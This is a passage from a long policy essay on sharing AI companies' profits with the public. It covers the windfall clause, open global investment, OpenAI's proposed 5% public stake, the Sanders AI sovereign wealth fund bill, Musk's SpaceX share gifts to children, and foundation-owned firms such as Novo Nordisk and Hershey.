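The simplest way to escape the clause would be to record the profits in another company. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries. They also think a company would gain little by selling its AI business to one that has not signed, because the sale price would count toward the seller's profit and the seller would owe part of that instead.

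A spin-off would be harder to deal with. A company could put its AI models into a new business and give the new shares to its existing shareholders. It would receive no payment, and each business's profits might stay below the 1% threshold. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind the new business too and apply the threshold to the combined profits.

Reinvestment is a bigger problem because it is legal and often sensible. If the company in the 2060 example spent another $2.32 trillion on research, its profit would fall to exactly 1% of GWP, and it would owe $24 billion instead of $488 billion. Wasting money just to avoid the clause would make no sense, since shareholders would lose 80 cents before tax for every 20 cents the public lost. But a company that wanted to expand anyway could keep its reported profit low for many years.

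O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting rules for later work. They do not want to punish prudent reinvestment, but a rule that always allowed it might never produce a payment. Market value would be harder to keep artificially low, because shareholders would object. But a charge based on market value could require cash from a company that had made no profit. Payment in new shares would avoid this problem but would dilute the other shareholders.

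The company might also try to change the contract once it understood how much it would owe. A business that earned more than 1% of GWP would be among the world's most powerful organizations. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might find a loophole, wear down its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest giving the recipient an ownership stake in the company and making the company pay the recipient's legal fees. The recipient could also get access to any AI that would otherwise help the company win in court.

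These measures depend on the recipient wanting to resist. The two parties to a contract can normally change it by agreement, so the recipient's independence matters as much as the wording. In 2025, OpenAI removed its profit caps with the approval of the nonprofit that stood to receive the excess, and most of the nonprofit's directors also joined the new company's board. Under a windfall clause, a recipient could give up its claim in the same way if the company chose its directors.

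*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) is more optimistic. It extends an existing mathematical model of companies racing to develop AI that would transform the economy. Under certain conditions in the model, joining a clause is in every company's interest and makes all of them fully safe. Companies that join early also do not want to back out when they learn more about their rivals' abilities. That result applies to companies that are still competing. It does not settle the problem of renegotiation, because a company that has already won has less to gain from keeping its promise.

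### Whether the clause would slow a race or speed it up

On the hopeful view, the clause would make a race less dangerous by reducing the difference between winning and losing. The winner would have to share its profits with everyone else, so companies would have less reason to neglect safety in order to finish first.

Larks argues that the clause could have the opposite effect if chief executives control the donations. An executive who could spend trillions of dollars on favorite causes would have more to gain from winning, and might also be desperate to stop a rival with different politics from controlling the money.

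At the rates in the 2060 example, a chief executive who owned 10% of the company would have a claim on $500 billion of the profit without the clause and $451 billion with it. That person would give up $49 billion but might get to decide where $488 billion in donations went. The executive could not spend the donations on personal luxuries but could use them to support many political projects. Larks doubts that company boards would provide much oversight.

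A commenter replied that the three recipients in the 2020 report would all be outside the company's control. Larks answered that he was criticizing how companies would probably apply the idea, since managers would have a lot of discretion in setting up the recipient. Anthropic's fund gives some support to this worry because Anthropic owns it and co-founders are among its first overseers. The objection is much weaker against a trust that independent trustees run for equal beneficiaries.

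Larks proposes naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. Equal cash payments to everyone would remove the extra prize for the winning chief executive, but $49 a year would do little to compensate a losing company's executives and investors. The clause might still make a race less intense if executives care about the rest of humanity, or if a shared beneficiary makes them trust each other more.

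Signing could also put a company at a disadvantage in raising money. If its rival has not signed, investors may prefer the rival because they can keep more of a windfall, and the more public-spirited company could then lose the race for lack of money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the public in shares and letting the company sell new preferred shares with a stronger claim on the profits. New investors would be paid before the public, much as OpenAI's capped investors once came before its nonprofit. This would help the company raise money but could greatly reduce the value of its promise.

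Larks also pointed out that the clause applies to profit before tax, and that American law generally limits a company's deduction for gifts to 10% of its taxable income. If a government taxed a windfall at 60% and the clause took 50% of the same profit, the company could owe more than it earned on each additional dollar. Calculating the donation from profit after tax would fix this.

### Open global investment

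The windfall clause leaves control of advanced AI with whoever already has it. O'Keefe and colleagues say that they deal with who should benefit from the technology and largely avoid who should govern it. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) addresses both questions. In its model, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people around the world could own part of them.

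Bostrom's model has five elements:

- wide international ownership of shares;
- a lower risk that a government will seize the company;
- stronger corporate governance;
- government rules for responsible AI development, possibly with a public-private partnership;
- further international agreements, as far as they are desirable and feasible.

Supporters of government control sometimes propose a national program like the Manhattan Project, and others want a new international organization. Bostrom describes open global investment as "basically the status quo", or at least a model that the present system partly resembles. He recommends it without great confidence. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he calls the model very imperfect but more inclusive and practical than prominent alternatives, and better suited to the incentives of those who would need to cooperate.

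With ordinary shares, a foreign government that bought 3% of a company would get 3% of the votes and dividends. But wide ownership alone does not guarantee this. Anyone with access to the American stock market can now buy Anthropic's Class A shares, but the founders still cast a majority of the general vote. If open investment is meant to give the world influence over AGI, corporate governance rules have to limit arrangements that give founders a majority of the vote regardless of how widely shares are held.

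However, shareholders with more power might put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic created its trust because it did not want people with a financial stake to have the final say on catastrophic risks. Even a million small investors in many countries might vote for a profitable but dangerous release. Bostrom's model therefore relies on government rules as well as shareholders' votes. According to Algon's (2025) summary of the proposal, *Open Global Investment*, the government would support companies' efforts to build AGI and would enforce safety rules on those companies.

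The host country would most likely be the United States. Other governments could buy shares and vote, but American officials would write and enforce most of the rules unless international agreements gave other countries a role. Owning shares would give a foreign government a financial interest in the company's success, which might make that government less eager to sabotage the company or start a rival project.

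The model also depends on the host respecting foreign investors' property. Algon reports Bostrom's argument that property rights are well tested, unlike new systems for governing AI. That is an advantage, but courts and governments have never had to protect ownership of a technology that might decide the balance of power between countries. Foreign shareholders could offer some protection, because a government that seized the company would anger many other countries. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar argument for companies that have promised to share a windfall globally.

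### People who cannot afford shares

Open investment distributes profits according to how much people invest. Suppose one person buys a single Anthropic share at the offer price of $83 and another invests $100,000. If the price rises tenfold, the first gains $747 and the second $900,000. Someone with no savings gains nothing directly. Returns also depend on when people invest. Anthropic was already worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing, so it would have to reach $15 trillion, without issuing new shares, for new buyers to see a tenfold rise.

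Governments and pension funds could invest on behalf of people who have no money to invest, though this would be much easier for rich countries. A 0.1% stake in Anthropic would have cost $1.5 billion at the offer price, a large sum for a poor country to put into one risky company. People without shares could also benefit from cheaper products or from taxes on AI companies, but most of the tax revenue would go to countries where those companies earn or report their profits.

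None of the five elements guarantees everyone free shares or a minimum payment. The fifth allows governments to add such a guarantee, and a windfall clause could provide it. In the 2060 example, shareholders around the world would keep about $4.5 trillion before tax, and a global trust would receive the other $488 billion for everybody.

Another option would be to give people free shares, but history suggests that this needs care. Yelizarova describes how Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state-owned companies after the Soviet Union fell. Many people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a small group became extremely rich. Czechoslovakia had better results with a similar program, but its economy was more stable and it ran a large public education campaign first. Poor people who received shares in an AI company might face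 the same pressure to sell early. A fund that held the shares for them and paid out the dividends would prevent that, but they would then depend on whoever ran the fund.

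## Public funds that would own AI shares

A government could own AI shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them. A *public wealth fund* is a publicly governed fund that owns investments and spends or pays out the returns for citizens. In 2026, OpenAI suggested that each of the largest AI developers donate 5% of its stock to such a fund, while Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill that would make them give up half.

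### OpenAI's voluntary plan

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) describes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would own a broad mix of long-term investments, in AI companies and in the rest of the economy, and pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund.

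In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the federal government 5% of its equity. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Sam Altman had raised the idea with President Trump and the commerce and treasury secretaries. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*, OpenAI wanted other leading developers to put 5% of their own stock into the same investment vehicle. None of them had publicly agreed. That month, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

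The talks left most of the terms open, including who would hold the shares. The companies might give them to a new national fund or put them into children's Trump Accounts. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions the Trump Accounts option and describes the talks as very preliminary.

Nobody had decided whether the shares would carry voting rights, either. The nearest precedent is the US government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel. The government received about 9.9% of Intel's common stock for $8.9 billion but no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A similar stake in OpenAI would let the public profit but give it very little say in the company. Even with ordinary voting rights, a 5% shareholder could not appoint a director, because only the OpenAI Foundation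 can.

Congress would probably have to act before the government could accept the shares. The administration acquired its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and Axios found no equivalent authority for AI developers. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) adds that the administration might instead use an existing or new government-affiliated entity.

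Congress would also have to decide what happens to the returns. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, explains that the federal government currently keeps the income from its company stakes without setting it aside for a particular purpose. A 5% federal stake in OpenAI would not by itself entitle any citizen to a payment.

### What the Sanders bill would require

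Sanders introduced a compulsory plan on June 18, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from any of these activities:

- running large AI data centers;
- making chips and other computing equipment for AI;
- developing or selling AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations;
- researching or making advanced robots for commercial or industrial use.

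Gross receipts are roughly a company's sales before costs, so a company that loses money could still owe the tax. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each company would pay by issuing new shares until the government held 50% of its stock. The company with 100 shares in the earlier example would have to issue another 100, because 50 new shares would give the government only a third. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each holder's percentage would fall by half. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, which was about 22.6% after the funding round of February 2026, would drop to about 11.3%. Under OpenAI's own plan, it would drop only to about 21.5%.

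Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares, including shares for its employees, it would have to give the government an equal number. The government's 50% would therefore not shrink as the company raised money, unlike the stakes of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. A company that underpaid would owe 60% of its stock instead of 50%.

The government would also receive half of each class of stock. Read literally, this includes the special shares that control OpenAI and Anthropic. The new fund would hold half of the Class N shares through which the OpenAI Foundation appoints directors. At Anthropic, it would hold half of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's Class T stock and a second Class F share, equal to the one the founders hold. The bill overrides any charter provision that would let a company's shareholders block the new shares. It does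 not specify who would prevail if the Foundation and the government, each with half of the Class N votes, wanted different directors.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members, subject to Senate confirmation, from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One member would represent labor and another would represent public safety or national security. Three more would be people with experience in managing large institutional funds, in AI and in privacy.

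The chair and vice-chair would need no particular background. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own AI stock, and they could not work for a covered company for five years after leaving.

The commission would also place as many representatives on each company's board as its votes allowed. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, aims for equal representation with the other owners. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could not defeat a united opposition, but many small shareholders never vote, so it would usually win.

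The fund's representatives would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could pursue these goals even if that reduced the company's profits, and nobody could sue them for it. A high return is not among the goals, although the public's payments would depend on the value of the shares.

The bill would give companies 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. Axios doubts that a large technology company could do this, since most of its products now use AI. The separated company could share directors only with other covered AI companies. This would apparently end the overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit.

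### What each American would receive

Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund could start by paying everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. The calculation, for about 340 million people, is:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion a year, and $350 billion ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,029 each

The table applies the same 5% payout to OpenAI's plan. The second row uses the valuation of about $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was seeking in its next funding round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). The third row uses Hill and Menke's estimate, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, for 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

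| Fund's holding | Value | Paid out each year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $3.5 billion | $10 |
| 5% of six large companies | $800 billion | $40 billion | $118 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |

OpenAI's offer looks tiny partly because it covers only one company. If all six companies took part, a family of four would receive about $470 a year, which is noticeable but would not replace the income from a lost job. Sanders's fund would pay the same family about $4,100.

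Hill and Menke treat Altman's fund as one the government would gradually use up. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year while their price rose 10% annually, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years, or roughly $410 per person per year. The fund would then be empty. They prefer a permanent fund that spends only its returns.

Sanders's $1,000 payment is not guaranteed. The bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. Congress would still have to vote for the money, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

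The fund would also need cash. Axios reads the bill as prohibiting the fund from selling shares, but the text bars only payouts that would require a sale. If the commission sold no shares, the money would have to come from dividends. If the companies paid out 1% of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders $700 billion a year, which would leave much less for chips and research. If the commission instead sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, reducing its voting power.

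Many Americans would also bear part of the cost, because pension funds and retirement accounts own technology stocks. Someone with $15,000 of retirement savings in the covered businesses would lose about $7,500 when the companies issued the new shares. That person would need more than seven years of $1,029 annual payments to recover the loss, while people who own no stock would gain immediately.

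### Alaska's oil fund as a model

Both plans draw on the example of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has saved part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. Schena puts the fund's size at $91 billion. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, fell to $1,000 in 2025 and is $1,200 for 2026.

Alaska's fund holds roughly $123,000 for each of the state's approximately 740,000 residents. Sanders's AI fund would hold about $20,600 per American. Alaska's annual dividend is only about 1% of the fund's value per resident, because the fund also helps pay for the state government. If the AI fund did the same, each person would receive about $200 a year and the rest would support public services.

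AI shares differ from oil revenue in ways that affect both the payments and the argument for them. Alaska collects oil money largely because the state owns the land and the minerals. It receives cash, which the fund's managers can invest in other industries, so past savings survive a collapse in the price of oil. A fund that holds only AI stock would lose value if the AI industry did. The fund in OpenAI's April proposal is closer to Alaska's in this respect, because it would invest across the economy.

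However, a fund concentrated in AI shares could insure workers against losing their jobs to AI better than a broad fund could. If AI companies become enormously profitable by replacing workers, their shares will be most valuable just when those workers need the money. Neither kind of fund would help people who lost their jobs to AI while the companies' shares were falling, which could happen if intense competition made the technology cheap and its makers unprofitable.

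Alaska's claim to its oil is also clearer than the public's claim to AI stock. Sanders argues that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, journalism and computer code, mostly without permission or payment. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* similarly argues that the models would be worthless without the public's data. These arguments support some payment from the companies that train models. They are a weaker reason to take half of a company that makes chips or industrial robots, and they do not show why the share should be 50%.

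If share prices fell, the public would bear half of the loss because it would own half of the companies. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. This is true in the sense that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, and the bill prohibits using the fund for bailouts.

### Whether Congress could take the shares

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If a court treated the transfer of shares to the fund as a taking, the government might owe shareholders about as much as it had received, and the fund would have nothing left to distribute.

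Sanders wrote the transfer as a tax, and taxes are not normally takings. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax, such as a tax on land, among the states by population, unless it is a tax on income. The bill labels its levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity", and Congress may impose excises without dividing them. Opponents could reply that AI activity only determines who pays. A company with $201 million of AI sales and one with $200 billion would each lose half its stock, which looks more like a tax on ownership. Courts have no close precedent for such a tax, so the outcome is hard to predict.

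The commission's independence could also be challenged in court. In recent years, the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to protect officials who exercise executive authority from dismissal. If it struck down the commissioners' protection, a president could replace them at will and control half the votes at every large AI company.

A voluntary donation avoids most of these problems, because shareholders can't easily claim a taking if their board gave the stock away. They could still argue that the directors wasted the company's assets. OpenAI's directors would have a good answer, because OpenAI is a public benefit corporation and its board may consider people other than stockholders.

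### Effects on investment

The usual economic objection is that investors will not put money into AI companies if the government may take half of their stake. A tax on existing shares takes no cash, chips or researchers from a company, so it would do little to discourage new projects if investors were sure it would never happen again. But they would have trouble being sure of that after Congress had done it once.

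The bill's continuing tax on new shares is a more concrete problem. Suppose the company with 100 shares is worth $1 billion and has just given the government 100 new shares, so each of the 200 shares is worth $5 million. The company then sells 25 new shares to pay for chips and must give the government 25 more. If the chips are worth exactly what they cost, new investors pay about $4.44 million per share, and the company raises $111 million. The original owners' 100 shares fall in value from $500 million to $444 million.

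The original owners therefore lose about 50 cents for every dollar the company raises. They gain only if the company can turn each new dollar into more than two dollars of value. This would be very expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised tens of billions of dollars at a time. They could borrow instead, because the bill does not tax debt, but heavy borrowing would make them more likely to fail in a bad year. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* notes that companies could not pay with existing shares to avoid issuing new stock.

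The $200 million threshold would also distort smaller companies' decisions. If a startup worth $10 billion with $199 million in sales sold slightly more, its owners would lose about $5 billion, so it might turn away customers for years.

Congress could fix much of this by exempting later share issues and phasing in the tax above the threshold. The public's percentage would then fall as companies raised money, but its shares might be worth more. A one-time 5% donation of new stock would cost existing shareholders a twentieth of the value of their shares, and would probably have little effect on investment if companies believed the government would not demand more later.

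### A government that regulates and profits

Government ownership could make regulators more lenient. News of OpenAI's offer came days after the government delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. If the government owned a stake, officials would be deciding whether to delay a product that would raise the value of the government's own shares. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a 5% public stake would lose $5 billion and a 50% stake $50 billion.

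*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) objects that public ownership of AI shares ties the public interest to corporate profits and valuations. The essay argues that there are better ways to reach Sanders's goals, though it does not oppose a fund outright.

A company that needs the government's approval has a reason to offer it shares. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5% proposal looked like a "political move" to win favor. Developers without a stake to offer might then receive worse treatment from the government.

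Supporters can reply that the government already profits from AI companies through corporate income tax and still regulates profitable industries. That is a fair point about a small stake, but half of the stock would be worth trillions of dollars, and annual payments to every voter would depend on it. Sanders would address this by giving the commission goals other than profit, including public safety, and making it publish its votes every quarter. Its representatives inside the company would probably learn about problems sooner than an outside agency, and they could vote against a dangerous release. They might be reluctant to do so if the public relied on the payments.

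### Political control of the votes

Sanders wants the government to have votes as well as money, so that elected officials and the people they appoint can help decide how companies use AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would create an entirely new system of regulation for the technology industry. Four of the seven commissioners could direct half the vote at every covered company. Four of Anthropic's seven founders already have slightly more power than that, but only over one company, and citizens have no influence on who the founders are.

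The danger of political control is greatest when one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Its leaders would then write the lists, choose the nominees, and confirm them, and four commissioners from that party would be enough for a majority. Such a commission could press companies to favor the party's supporters or to change how their models answer political questions. The rule against coordinating competing companies would not prevent this, since it covers only how they compete.

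Congress could reduce the risk by making the fund's shares nonvoting, as Anthropic did with its Class N stock. The public would receive the same dividends, and regulators would keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Sanders would probably find this unacceptable, because the founders and investors would keep control of the technology. As a compromise, Congress could let the fund vote only on a few questions, such as whether to sell the company or remove its safety commitments.

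### People outside the United States

Sanders bases his claim on the knowledge of all humanity, but his bill would pay only people in the United States. Much of the writing, art and code that companies used to train their models came from other countries. If the fund divided its $350 billion a year among the world's 8.3 billion people, each would receive about $42, similar to the annual payment in the windfall clause's example.

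Foreigners who own stock in the covered companies would lose half the value of their holdings without compensation. Investors from the United Arab Emirates have put money into OpenAI and Anthropic, and the governments of foreign investors might respond by limiting American companies' access to capital or energy. People abroad who lose work to American AI would have no claim on the fund.

OpenAI's April paper also focuses on the United States, but it acknowledges that solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder. Neither plan includes a mechanism for making them global. Other governments can create their own funds, and Schena lists Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among those that have begun planning AI-focused funds. Most countries have no leading AI developer to tax, so they would have to buy shares at market prices, which open global investment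 would allow.

### Giving shares directly to children

Elon Musk plans to put SpaceX stock in children's own accounts rather than in a public fund. On November 25, 2026, he doubled his October promise of one share for every American child. SpaceX, whose business includes AI as well as rockets, will give one newly issued share to each active Trump Account, and Musk will add one from his own holdings. The two shares were worth about $255 per child at that day's closing price, or nearly $18 billion for 70 million accounts (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*).

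SpaceX's half of the gift would reduce other shareholders' ownership by about 0.5% but their voting power by only about 0.1%. The new shares carry one vote each and another class carries ten, so Musk would keep roughly 82% of the votes. SpaceX plans to transfer its shares in December, and Musk plans to give his in June 2027, once he is free to transfer his stock. Families generally cannot sell donated stock for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first. This protects them from the pressure to sell early, which undermined Russia's share vouchers.

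Direct gifts leave no manager or politician in charge of the money. But adults receive nothing, and each child's gift depends on a single company. *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the stock had fallen about 13% since the October promise. SpaceX has not explained whether accounts parents have not yet claimed will qualify. Musk has since promised another share every year without explaining how that would work, and a child has no obvious way to enforce the promise.

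### Taxing AI companies instead

A government could also tax AI companies in cash and pay the money to citizens, without owning any shares. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "digital dividend", funded by taxes on the digital sector, and lists it among possible responses to unemployment above historical peaks, alongside taxes on AI use and public funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic said it was "not yet ready to advocate" specific policies for that scenario. Sanders's bill overstates the company's commitment by naming it among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund.

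Anthropic recommends introducing one form of share ownership immediately. It wants Congress to extend the new federal investment accounts from children to working-age adults, starting with those most exposed to AI, and to let AI companies contribute stock. Anthropic accepts that such accounts grow too slowly to compensate people who lose their jobs soon.

A digital dividend would avoid the conflicts that come with votes and board seats. The government could also collect a tax on revenue or computing from companies that pay no dividends to shareholders. To give every American $1,000 a year, it would have to raise $340 billion annually, and companies would probably pass on part of a tax on AI use to their customers. A tax also raises nothing from a company until it makes the sales or profits that Congress has chosen to tax, whereas a shareholder can sell a share now at a price that reflects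 huge profits investors expect in 20 years.

### Opinion polls and the bill's prospects

Americans seem to like the idea of public ownership. In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults by the polling company Verasight, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund (The Next Web, *Most Americans now say the public should own half*). Support was 64% when the question named Sanders as the sponsor (InvestmentNews, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, 2026). Even then, 48% of Republicans were in favor (Verasight, 2026).

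Those numbers are high for such a radical proposal, but the survey began on the day Sanders introduced the bill, so few respondents can have known its details. Support might fall once people heard about the cost to their retirement accounts. In a separate poll, JUST Capital found that 65% of Americans thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from AI companies' wealth. Most groups' first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, and only the youngest respondents leaned toward public stakes and similar arrangements. Public support for sharing the money is therefore better established than support for owning the companies.

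FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) shows that the Senate referred the bill to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and lists no action since. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

*Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November 2026 elections and that Sanders plans to introduce several AI bills in 2027. That improves the chance of a hearing or a committee vote. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. Democrats could try to pass the tax with a simple majority as part of a budget bill, though the Senate's rules would probably exclude the forced separation of companies and perhaps the commission's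 powers.

A smaller stake has a better chance, because Trump has shown interest in one. CoinGape reports that when TIME asked him whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might". A law that let the government accept donated shares could attract votes from both parties, but Democrats and the White House would first have to agree on who votes the shares and whether citizens have a right to the returns.

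## What older foundation-owned companies show

OpenAI's present structure is little more than a year old, and Anthropic's has operated in a listed company for only a few weeks. But some charitable foundations, mostly in northern Europe, have controlled large businesses for generations. An *industrial foundation*, or enterprise foundation, is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in an operating business. The founder usually donated the shares, the foundation's board typically chooses its own successors, and nobody owns the foundation. Industrial foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, according to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018). Bosch in Germany, Tata in India and Rolex in Switzerland have similar owners.

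Most founders seem to have cared more about the company than about the charity. *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (Thomsen and Hansmann, 2013) points out that a founder who mainly wanted to fund good causes would have told the foundation to sell the company and spread its investments. Foundation charters usually require the foundation to keep the company instead. Danish law has even accepted running a business for the good of society as a charitable aim in itself.

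### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has two classes of shares. Each A share carries ten votes and each B share one. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds all the A shares and some B shares through its wholly owned investment company, Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* puts its stake at 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes.

The share counts in Novo Nordisk's US annual filing show how one becomes the other. There are about 1.075 billion A shares and 3.390 billion B shares, and Novo Holdings has about 178 million of the B shares:

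(1.075 billion × 10 + 0.178 billion) ÷ (1.075 billion × 10 + 3.390 billion) ≈ 77.3%

Novo Nordisk could issue about 7.7 billion new B shares to other investors before the Novo Nordisk Foundation lost its voting majority. That would nearly triple the number of shares and cut the foundation's part of the profits from 28% to about 10%. The foundation's articles require it to keep a controlling interest in Novo Nordisk and in Novonesis, a second listed company in the group, so it cannot sell its control of either.

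Novo Holdings also separates the foundation's grantmaking from its investments. It collects dividends from the two companies, manages a portfolio of other assets and gives the foundation money for grants. Its income from the group's companies was DKK 15.4 billion in 2025, or about $2.4 billion. According to its *2025 Year in Review*, the Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded 2,206 grants that year for purposes including health research, the green transition and Denmark's life science industry.

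The foundation can therefore keep paying for grants without selling its controlling shares, as long as the company pays dividends. But the dividends are small relative to its wealth. The DKK 15.4 billion was about 2.2% of Novo Holdings' total assets, while a 5% payout, the American rate for private foundations, would have been about DKK 35 billion.

Keeping one dominant holding is also risky. Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd* (2026) reported that Novo Holdings' assets fell 34% in 2025, from DKK 1.06 trillion to DKK 694 billion, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price collapsed. A foundation free to sell its shares could have protected more of its future grants.

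### How the foundation replaced the board in 2025

Novo Nordisk had become Europe's most valuable company on the success of Wegovy, then lost much of the American market to Eli Lilly. The foundation pushed for the chief executive's early exit in May 2025, according to RTÉ's *Novo Nordisk chair and independent directors to exit in strategy dispute*. Mike Doustdar took over in August and announced 9,000 job cuts.

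The foundation then blamed the board for reacting too slowly. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. Novo Nordisk (2025), citing the foundation's control of most of the votes, announced on October 21 that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would step down.

Shareholders met 24 days later and elected four new directors. One of them, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, became its chair while remaining chair of the foundation. One non-independent director and four directors elected by employees stayed on.

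Other shareholders could do little more than protest. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained when Sørensen stood for election in November 2025 and for re-election in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). Sørensen won both votes. Novo Nordisk (2025) reported after the November meeting that he had promised to look after the interests of all shareholders. The foundation planned for him to stay only two or three years.

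Calatayud reports in *Novo Nordisk verkürzt Namen auf Novo* that by September 2026 the company had raised its sales and profit forecasts after launching a pill version of Wegovy, though disappointing trial results worried some investors. It is hard to credit the new board with the improvement, because Doustdar had started the turnaround before the board arrived.

The dispute is good evidence that a foundation can use its votes forcefully after decades in control. But this foundation wanted the company to compete better, as did most other shareholders. An AI foundation or trust may have to use its votes to make a company earn less, and Novo Nordisk is not an example of that.

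### Hershey and the sale that Pennsylvania stopped

In the United States, the best-known case is Hershey, the chocolate company. Its founder, Milton Hershey, set up a school for orphaned boys with his wife, Catherine, in 1909, and in 1918 he gave his stock in the company to the school's trust. By 2002 the trust owned about 31% of the shares and held 77% of the votes, almost the same split as at Novo Nordisk. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey stock.

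In July 2002 the trustees announced that they were exploring a sale of the company to diversify the trust's assets. This was reasonable for a trust whose main purpose was to house and educate children in need, but Hershey was the largest employer in its home town, and workers and residents protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale because it could harm the community. The court issued a preliminary injunction on September 4.

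The chewing-gum maker Wrigley still offered about $12.5 billion. The trust's board rejected the offer by 10 votes to 7 on September 17 and abandoned the sale. Pennsylvania then passed a law giving the attorney general a stronger role in any future sale of control by such a trust.

*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), by the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, estimates that the cancelled sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which the trust bore about $850 million. Adjusted for general market movements, Hershey's share price rose by over 25% when the trustees announced the plan and fell by nearly 12% after they dropped it.

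Their figures measure only the loss to shareholders. They do not count the jobs that the town kept, and a buyer might have paid a high price partly because it expected to close factories. But the trust existed for the schoolchildren, and Fisher's intervention left them with a less valuable and less diversified endowment. An attorney general can be very effective at blocking a charity's plans and still put voters ahead of the people the charity serves. California's officials could face similar pressure over OpenAI, a large employer in their state.

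### What the studies measured

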